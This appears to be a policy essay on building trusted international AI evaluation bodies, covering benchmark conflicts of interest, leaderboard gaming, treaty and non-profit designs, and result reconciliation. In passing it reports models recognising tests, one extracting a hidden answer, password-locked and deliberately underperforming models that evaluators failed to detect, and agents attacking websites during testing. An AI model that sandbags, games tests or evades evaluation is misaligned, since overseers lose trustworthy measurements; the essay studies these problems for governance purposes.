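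*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) argues that even full access to a model and its training records does not solve the problem. That may be too pessimistic. With such access, Anthropic's researchers suppressed the patterns inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 that seemed to represent recognising a test, and the model then misbehaved somewhat more often. The increase gives a rough idea of how much recognising tests had improved the model's earlier results. But nobody can yet show that the method finds all such patterns, and only the developer can use it on a closed model.

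### OpenAI and the FrontierMath problems

Besides these technical problems, AI measurement has had failures of trust that resemble those of older bodies. One concerned who had paid for FrontierMath.

Epoch AI announced the FrontierMath benchmark in November 2024 without mentioning that OpenAI had funded it. The following month, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of the problems, when earlier models had solved less than 2%. Epoch disclosed the funding only after that announcement, and gave the details in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* after a public complaint in January 2025. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them and could see nearly all of the problems and solutions. Epoch had needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the company's involvement, and many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about it.

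The Decoder reports that Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch told critics the group should have pushed harder to be open about its partnership with OpenAI. He also said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on the FrontierMath problems. In the discussion under *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, one reader offered to bet at even odds that the company would refuse to put that promise in writing.

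In this case, as in the old audit system in Gujarat, a measured party paid the measurer. The difference is that OpenAI also had most of the answers, while its competitors did not. Even if OpenAI kept its promise, it could have used the problems to decide which version of a model to release.

Epoch has since made several changes. It withholds the solutions to some problems from OpenAI, and in Tier 4 it withholds some problems altogether. It states the funding on the benchmark's own page and has reported results separately for the problems it holds back. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* gives these figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro:

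| | Problems whose solutions OpenAI had | Problems whose solutions Epoch withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1 to 3 | 52% solved | 42% solved |
| Tier 4 | 25% solved | 55% solved |

If OpenAI had trained the model on the solutions, the model should have done better in the first column, but in Tier 4 it did much worse there. Neither difference is statistically significant, so a modest advantage could have gone undetected, but there is no sign of a large one. An Anthropic model also took first place in June 2026 without such access. This evidence is fairly reassuring about the scores, but Epoch could provide it only because it had withheld some answers.

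### Private tests on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a website where people ask a question, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site turns millions of votes into a ranking that companies advertise. In April 2025 researchers from the Canadian AI company Cohere and several universities published *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a study that accused the site of favouring large developers.

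"The Leaderboard Illusion", a 2025 study of Chatbot Arena, a site that ranks AI models by users' votes, found that a few companies could test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best result. Meta had tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4. The study also estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the data from the site, while 83 open-weight models together had received about 30%. Companies can use this data to train models to win votes.

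Choosing the best of many results raises a score even when no version is better than the rest. Suppose 27 versions are equally good, and chance typically moves each one's rating by about ten points. The highest-rated one will, on average, be rated about 20 points too high. In a small test of this, researchers entered two identical copies of a Cohere model, which received ratings 17 points apart.

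LMArena, the organisation that runs the site, replied that it had described its policy on private tests in March 2024, that any developer could submit more versions, and that some of the study's figures were wrong. It refused to publish scores for unreleased models because the public could not use those models to check the results. It accepted another criticism and said it would change how it chose the models to show. Cohere competes in the same ranking, so its researchers were not neutral either, but their experiment was simple enough for others to repeat.

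That same month, Meta reached second place on LMArena's leaderboard with an "experimental" version of Llama 4 that it had tuned for conversation. The released version later ranked 32nd. LMArena said that Meta should have made the difference clearer, published more than 2,000 of the paired answers, and promised to update its rules. LMArena has since become a company that sells evaluations to AI developers, which gives it a new conflict of interest.

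In one story, readers of a score could not see who had paid, and in the other they could not see how many attempts had been made to get the result. Readers of the World Bank's altered rankings were in a similar position.

### How far the nuclear comparison holds

Many proposals for measuring AI internationally take the International Atomic Energy Agency as their model. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics of the comparison object that AI has uses throughout the economy, that private companies develop it, and that it is digital and hard to detect.

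The biggest difference between measuring nuclear programs and measuring AI systems may be that nuclear inspectors can handle what they measure. They can count centrifuges, weigh containers and put seals on doors. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol over a connection to OpenAI's computers, using versions that OpenAI supplied. An evaluator in this position has to trust that the version it tests is the one customers will get. The two can differ, as they did when Meta entered one version of a model in Chatbot Arena and released another to the public.

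The developer may also control what the evaluator publishes. OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve METR's report, as they had with its GPT-5 report the year before. METR says their review did not change its conclusions, and that it had an informal understanding that they would check only for confidential information. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion that relied on private information. METR therefore warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

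The statistical methods used in inspections do not carry over well either, because they require a list of items to sample. Nobody can list everything a general-purpose model might do, so evaluators have no similar way to calculate the chance that a test has missed something. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes a related problem in risk assessment. Engineers can usually specify in advance how a reactor might fail, but models in open-ended settings can fail in ways nobody has listed.

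The difference between evaluating AI systems and inspecting nuclear sites is easy to exaggerate. Nuclear inspectors also depend on the governments they inspect for access, as they have found in Iran, and they had no list of Iraq's secret buildings. AI developers need some physical equipment, including advanced chips, which several works in Hatz's review compare to nuclear material. Inspectors could count the chips in a data centre, which would indicate how large a model a country could train, but not what the model could do.

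Hatz argues that comparing AI with nuclear technology can be useful even where the two differ, because past failures are also instructive. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have created an international authority over nuclear technology. One work in the review concludes that the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance. Chinese officials could easily suspect the same of an AI inspectorate that used American tests, however good the tests were.

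### Evidence on specific risks

Governments can still learn from evaluations despite these problems. Most of the problems are worst for broad claims, such as that a model is safe or is eight months behind its rivals, and narrower claims are easier to check.

If an evaluator reports that a model can break into a particular program, other governments can check by running the attack themselves, without needing a theory of hacking ability. Similarly, METR's finding that GPT-5.6 Sol extracted a hidden answer is not in doubt, even though METR's time horizon for the model is unreliable. A flawed answer key or the model's awareness of being tested doesn't make such a demonstration less convincing.

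Evidence that a model cannot do something is weaker than evidence that it can, but evaluators can still state it precisely. If a model has a 1% chance of completing a certain attack on each attempt, ten attempts would all fail about 90% of the time (0.99¹⁰), while 300 attempts would all fail only about 5% of the time. So if 300 attempts all fail, two rival governments can agree that the success rate on that task, with those tools and instructions, is probably below 1%. They may still disagree about whether better instructions would raise it, or whether the model deliberately underperformed.

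Governments have begun to test narrow questions of this kind together. South Korea and Singapore recently tested whether AI agents leak data, according to *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, a commentary on the OECD's AI policy website. The commentary also argues that standardised evaluations could lower companies' costs across borders, even if some countries require the tests and others leave them voluntary. The OECD's system for chemical safety tests already lowers costs this way.

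Data leaks are easy to test for, since an evaluator can plant a fake password and see whether the agent reveals it. It is much harder to prove that a model gives useful help with biological weapons, because the evaluator might have to show other governments the instructions the model produced, and those could help someone build a weapon.

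## How could an AI evaluation body be built so that several governments rely on it?

Rival governments could check narrow claims about AI models, but somebody has to pay for the tests, get access to the models and decide what to publish. In September 2026 a group of governments proposed exploring an international institution that could do this. The United States and China, whose companies build most of the leading models, did not sign.

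### What governments have asked for

Leaders of 20 countries and the European Commission launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) on 21 September. They want companies to test models before release and give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks. They want governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when a model crosses a capability threshold.

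The first signatories included Germany, Canada, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa, and by Finland's count nearly 30 countries now support the statement. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) reports that Britain and France were also missing at the launch, and that the text is not binding and sets no thresholds. Only five of the ten members of NAAIMES, the network of national AI institutes, signed at first: Australia, Canada, the European Union, Kenya and Singapore.

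The next day President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme" to control AI (Gulf News, *Trump brands global AI rules a 'globalist scheme' in UN address*). On 19 November, at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen, he again opposed "any form of globalist regulation" (The Daily Jagran, *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'*, 2026).

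The Trump administration has been less hostile to testing than to rules. In late September it agreed with China to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are nearly identical except that the US one says "Super Intelligence" where the Chinese one says AI. In November Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). After Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)).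 Testing a model could not verify that commitment, because it concerns how armies behave.

On 9 November President Emmanuel Macron of France brought governments and AI companies together to agree the Paris Call. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists the first signatories as the leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway, ten companies (including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft) and four civil society groups. The signatories committed to a common framework for evaluating advanced models and named NAAIMES as a way to make results more comparable. They also agreed to publish their non-sensitive findings in a standard format and to create a public repository.

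The prime ministers of Britain and Japan and the US Treasury secretary also took part in the Paris meeting, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026), but none of their countries was on that first list. The French presidency specified no timetable or penalties. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed that countries could supervise models in different ways (Libnanews, *International security of the AI*, 2026).

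Governments with such different views on regulation are more likely to join a body that only measures than one that also makes rules. The Call for Control asks for one institution that could do both, which gives the US government an easy reason to reject the whole proposal.

### National institutes that accept each other's tests

The quickest option is to build on NAAIMES. Each government would still fund its own institute and appoint its head. A small shared office would organise joint tests, and members would accept results from any institute that did well in them. Governments already accept each other's data in a similar way under the OECD's system for chemical safety tests.

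This would not need a treaty, and rivals already cooperate this way in physical measurement. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, is also the US national metrology institute, and it takes part in comparisons of weights and other physical standards with its Chinese counterpart. China has no single government institute for AI like Britain's, but in February 2025 several of its universities and research institutes formed an association to play that role abroad. These institutions could join a comparison without joining the network.

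Access to models is the weak point. In the autumn of 2026 the Trump administration asked American developers not to share unreleased models with Britain's AI Security Institute, and Anthropic stopped British officials from reviewing Claude Mythos 5.1 (LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*). The Telegraph reported that Washington had reversed its request by 11 October (relayed in Rozen's *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says*). Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, told the UN in September that he wanted Britain to be an "honest broker" on AI standards, but that role is difficult for a country whose testers can lose access when one of the parties objects.

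To reduce this dependence, members could agree that at least two institutes test each important model, one of them outside the developer's country. The developer's government would promise in writing not to block the foreign institute. It could break the promise, but other governments would notice. Institutes could also send their results to their own ministers and all members at the same time, so that no minister could hide a finding.

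### A treaty agency

In May 2023 OpenAI's leaders suggested that the world would eventually need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency for the most powerful AI systems. Such a body would inspect systems, require audits and test whether developers met safety standards. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, said the following month that he was favourable to the idea.

A treaty agency could require each member to pay a fixed share of the agency's budget. On the UN's current scale, the United States would pay about 22% and China about 20%, so over two-fifths of the money would come from the two countries the agency most needed to inspect. A legal duty to pay would reduce the risk of depending on them, but governments can still pay late, as the United States has often done at the UN.

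At the International Atomic Energy Agency, a board of 35 states appoints the head, with the approval of the full membership. An inspected state can reject individual inspectors. An AI agency could let states reject a few evaluators with obvious conflicts of interest, but a state that could reject any number of them would effectively be choosing its own evaluators.

The main advantage of a treaty is a legal right of access. But companies own the models, so each member would also have to pass a law requiring its companies to cooperate. In the United States, the treaty would need the support of two-thirds of the Senate.

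Robert Trager and colleagues proposed a way around part of this problem in 2023. Their agency would certify countries instead of companies, by checking whether each government properly supervised its own AI industry. Members could then refuse to import products that relied on AI from uncertified countries. The agency would not need to hold companies' secrets, which should make it easier to accept. But governments would still have to trust each other's tests of AI models, so the agency would also need joint testing.

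Treaties are also slow. President Eisenhower proposed a nuclear agency in December 1953 and it was founded in 1957, but its members did not agree on the standard inspection agreement used today until the early 1970s. Even small changes can take years. After the Salisbury poisoning of March 2018, members of the chemical weapons treaty used a simplified procedure to add Novichok agents to its list of controlled chemicals, and the change took effect in June 2020. An AI test might go out of date in that time. A treaty should therefore let technical staff choose the tests, while governments decide which dangers to test for and how serious a result must be for them to meet.

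Technical work can begin before governments agree on a treaty. Scientists from both sides of the Cold War began designing a worldwide seismic network in 1976 and held large trials of it long before governments finished the nuclear test-ban treaty in 1996. Institutes could develop joint AI tests in the same way, although these tests would become obsolete much sooner than the seismologists' methods did.

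### A non-profit with a common fund

Under several recent proposals, companies would pay for evaluations but not choose the evaluator. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) describes a US federal body that would accredit AI auditors, collect fees from companies that opted in, and assign an auditor to each audit. This resembles the reformed audits in Gujarat, but those included repeat checks, which an AI fund would also have to pay for.

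In 2023, Ross Gruetzemacher and colleagues proposed an international consortium of AI developers and independent evaluators. They wanted it to divide the work better and correct the incentives that discourage evaluators from being frank. Including developers would help with access, but it would also give them a say in how outsiders judge them.

In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed an American standards body that AI companies would fund and the US government would back. Independent members would hold a majority on its board, according to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*. At first, companies would voluntarily submit their models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before its developer could deploy it in the United States.

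According to the voluntary AEF-1 standard, evaluators often need at least 20 working days. Thirty days contain about 21, so a second evaluator would have almost no time to repeat a disputed test. The review would have to start earlier, perhaps with a version of the model still in training.

Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* recommends that an independent non-profit run a common fund, partly because rival companies that pool their money may face problems under competition law. The fund would also need published criteria for who counts as an independent assessor. The Meridian Institute, an independent non-profit, at first ran the AI Safety Fund, which AI companies and philanthropists created in 2023.

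A common fund does not prevent capture if one company supplies most of it. Suppose a body needs $100 million a year. If governments pay half and ten companies pay $5 million each, the body loses 5% of its budget if one company leaves. If fees instead depend on revenue and the largest company pays $30 million, its threat to leave could affect a report. The fund could cap each payer's share at 10% and collect three years' fees in advance.

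Rival companies on the board might expose each other's faults, but they would all benefit from easier tests. The models of advice discussed earlier suggest that consulting several experts adds little when they are all biased in the same direction. Companies should therefore be able to correct factual errors and comment on methods, but not vote on findings.

A non-profit cannot by itself make a company hand over a model, but governments could put pressure on companies by refusing to buy models that it had not tested. The Federation of American Scientists designed its clearinghouse for American law, and officials in Beijing would have little reason to trust it more than they trust CAISI. An international version would need board members from several regions and a host country that could not dismiss them.

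| | National institutes | Treaty agency | Jointly funded non-profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Each government pays for its own institute | All members, in fixed shares | Governments and companies, with a cap on each |
| Who appoints the head | National ministers | A council of states | A board with an independent majority |
| Access to models | Whatever each institute can negotiate or its law provides | A duty under the treaty and national laws | Contracts, which governments could make a condition of purchase |
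| Who controls the methods | A joint technical committee | Technical staff, within limits that states set | A technical committee without company votes |
| Who decides what to publish | Each institute, under common rules | The agency, under rules in the treaty | The non-profit, under rules in its contracts |
| Who must respond to a finding | Nobody, unless members agree otherwise | Member governments | Companies that signed the contract |

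Governments could also combine these forms. National institutes could begin with joint tests, a common fund could pay evaluators from countries without an institute, and a treaty could later add a right of access.

### When two institutes disagree

All three forms need a procedure for handling conflicting results. The example below uses invented figures and the score that metrologists use to compare national standards.

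Two institutes give the same 500 tasks to the same model. Institute A reports that the model solves 62% of them, and institute B reports 70%. Each gives an expanded uncertainty of 5 percentage points, which covers random variation between runs and grading mistakes. It does not cover variation from the choice of tasks, because that affects both institutes equally.

score = (70 − 62) / √(5² + 5²) = 8 / 7.07 ≈ 1.13

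The score is above 1, so the results disagree. The institutes should not report only the average, 66%, because that would hide the disagreement. They also should not be able to revise their margins. If each had claimed a margin of 6 points instead of 5, the score would have been 0.94 and they would have passed. The protocol therefore has to fix the method for calculating uncertainty before the test, and the institutes have to submit sealed results before either sees the other's.

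They should first confirm that they tested the same version of the model. For an open-weight model, they can compare digital fingerprints of the files. For a closed model, they need a signed statement from the developer that the versions match, and they can also send the same control questions to both copies.

Next, each institute grades the other's transcripts:

| | Graded by A | Graded by B |
|---|---|---|
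| Answers from A's run | 62% | 64% |
| Answers from B's run | 68% | 70% |

B's run scores 6 points better than A's whichever institute grades the answers, so grading explains only 2 points of the 8-point gap. Reviewers read the disputed answers and find that A's software had rejected correct ones because of their format. Correcting this error brings A's result to 64% and lowers the comparison score to 0.85.

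The institutes now formally agree, but they should finish the checks anyway. If they stopped as soon as the score fell below 1, they would tend to accept whichever explanation they tried first. They compare their settings and find that B let the model write three times as much text per task. A repeats the test with B's limit and gets 69%, which leaves a gap of one point.

The joint report should give both scores, about 64% with the shorter limit and 69% to 70% with the longer one. If governments have agreed to meet when a model scores above 65%, only the score with the longer limit would lead to a meeting. When the test concerns a dangerous ability, governments should use the longer limit, because an attacker would.

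Now that the institutes know the cause, they can reasonably average the two results from the longer limit. If the remaining errors are independent, the average is 69.5% with a margin of about 3.5 points, so the whole range, from 66% up, is above the threshold. Neither result's own range is entirely above it.

If the two institutes could not explain the gap between their scores, the protocol should require them to publish both and mark the result as unresolved. A third institute, chosen by lot from countries with no stake in the model, would repeat the test by a fixed deadline. Until then, governments could provisionally use the higher score for any dangerous ability, since a model can fail a task because of poor instructions but rarely completes a hard one by accident.

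Two institutes can agree and still both be wrong, so they also need tests with known answers. In 2024 Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues trained models to hide an ability unless the instructions included a password. An organiser could send such a model to every institute and see which ones found the hidden ability, as the chemical weapons laboratories are sent samples with undisclosed contents. Many institutes might miss it. In 2025 researchers from Britain's institute and elsewhere trained some of a set of five models to underperform on purpose, and the colleagues who tested all five could not reliably tell which had been trained this way.

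### Who sees the results

The Paris Call's promise to publish "non-sensitive findings" depends on who decides what is sensitive. If companies decide, they can withhold whatever embarrasses them. If nobody withholds anything, the report may teach readers how to attack a power grid. The body could instead sort information into tiers before it tests a model:

| Who sees it | What they see |
|---|---|
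| Everyone | The model version, the dates, who paid, how much access and time the evaluators had, the main scores with their uncertainty, and how many findings the body withheld |
| All participating governments | The full report, including which safeguards failed and any changes the developer requested |
| Other accredited evaluators | Test questions, settings and transcripts, so that they can repeat the work |
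| The developer and a few named officials | Working attacks on software, or instructions that could help someone make a weapon |

Publishing the number of withheld findings would have little downside. A reader who learned that a report contained 40 findings and omitted three could ask why if the next report omitted 20. The body could also publish a digital fingerprint of the sealed material, so that if it released the material years later, anyone could check that nobody had altered it.

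Governments outside the most restricted tier would still have to trust the officials inside it, as they had to trust the OPCW about the control sample in the Salisbury case. An AI body could let a few experts from countries with opposed interests read the restricted material in a secure room and report only whether it supports the finding. Where possible, evaluators should also test the AI system on a harmless task that requires similar skills, and publish that test in full.

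Developers have a different worry, that evaluators will leak their models, while evaluators worry that developers will see their test questions and train on them. In a small trial with Anthropic and Britain's institute, the non-profit OpenMined ran a test inside a protected area of a computer chip, so that neither side had to reveal its model or questions. The trial used an old, small model, so the method still has to be shown to work on the largest ones.

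### A duty to answer

An AI evaluation body's findings could go unanswered, as most of the UN's methane alerts did, unless someone has a duty to reply. Governments are unlikely to let an international body block a product, but they might accept a duty to explain what they are doing about a warning.

The US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but cannot make rules, provides a model. When it sends a recommendation to the transport secretary, the law gives the secretary 90 days to say in writing whether the department will adopt it. The board has long said that recipients adopt more than four-fifths of its recommendations. The duty to reply may not explain that rate, since the board chooses what to recommend and has a strong reputation.

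For a fast-moving AI model, 90 days would be too long. A developer might have ten working days to fix the fault, dispute the finding with evidence, or explain why it was doing neither. If the finding crossed an agreed threshold, the developer's home government would also have to respond. The body would publish these responses, with dangerous details removed, and list anyone who had not responded.

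The threshold could also trigger a meeting of governments, as the Call for Control suggests. A meeting would not commit any government to a particular response, but a minister would have to attend and explain. Warnings about the most urgent findings could be sent the same day through the new channel between Washington and Beijing.

About 400 scientists called in October for a related body that would set standards for containing AI systems that are good at hacking and keep a register of serious incidents (CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*). The register could make it easier to see which warnings developers had ignored. If a company dismissed a finding and an incident followed, it would have to defend that dismissal.

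### A body without the United States or China

An evaluation body could test many important models even if neither the United States nor China joined. Chinese companies release many of their best models with open weights, and evaluators can buy access to American models once they are on sale. The European Commission, whose president signed the Call for Control, can demand more access under the AI Act. A company might respond by keeping a model out of Europe, but it would lose a large market.

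Many governments could use these findings, since few can assess the most capable models themselves. A Kenyan ministry choosing between an American and a Chinese model could get a more impartial opinion from a body that Kenya helped govern than from CAISI or the developers.

But such a body would usually see models too late. In 2026 AI agents attacked outside websites while companies were still testing them, and only someone with access before release could have given a warning. In the autumn the US government showed that it could cut off even a close ally's access to unreleased American models. Without American and Chinese cooperation, the body could advise buyers but could not verify that the two countries were complying with an agreement to limit what they build.

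Formal membership may matter less than taking part in the measurements. Neither the United States nor China has ratified the test-ban treaty, yet both host stations for its monitoring network. They could similarly take part in a joint AI test without joining an institution.

Governments could begin by testing one American and one Chinese open-weight model, so that neither country had to reveal a secret. Evaluators in both countries would measure how often each model leaked planted passwords. Each team would send its sealed results to a third country, perhaps Singapore, which would open both sets together and calculate the comparison score. If the results disagreed, neither country would lose much, and both would learn which parts of the method needed work.

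Agreement on leaked passwords would give evaluators in both countries a record of results that their governments had seen a rival confirm, though it would not settle what either country's secret models can do. Bessent's planned exchange of testing practices is a natural place to propose it. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, the two presidents are expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.
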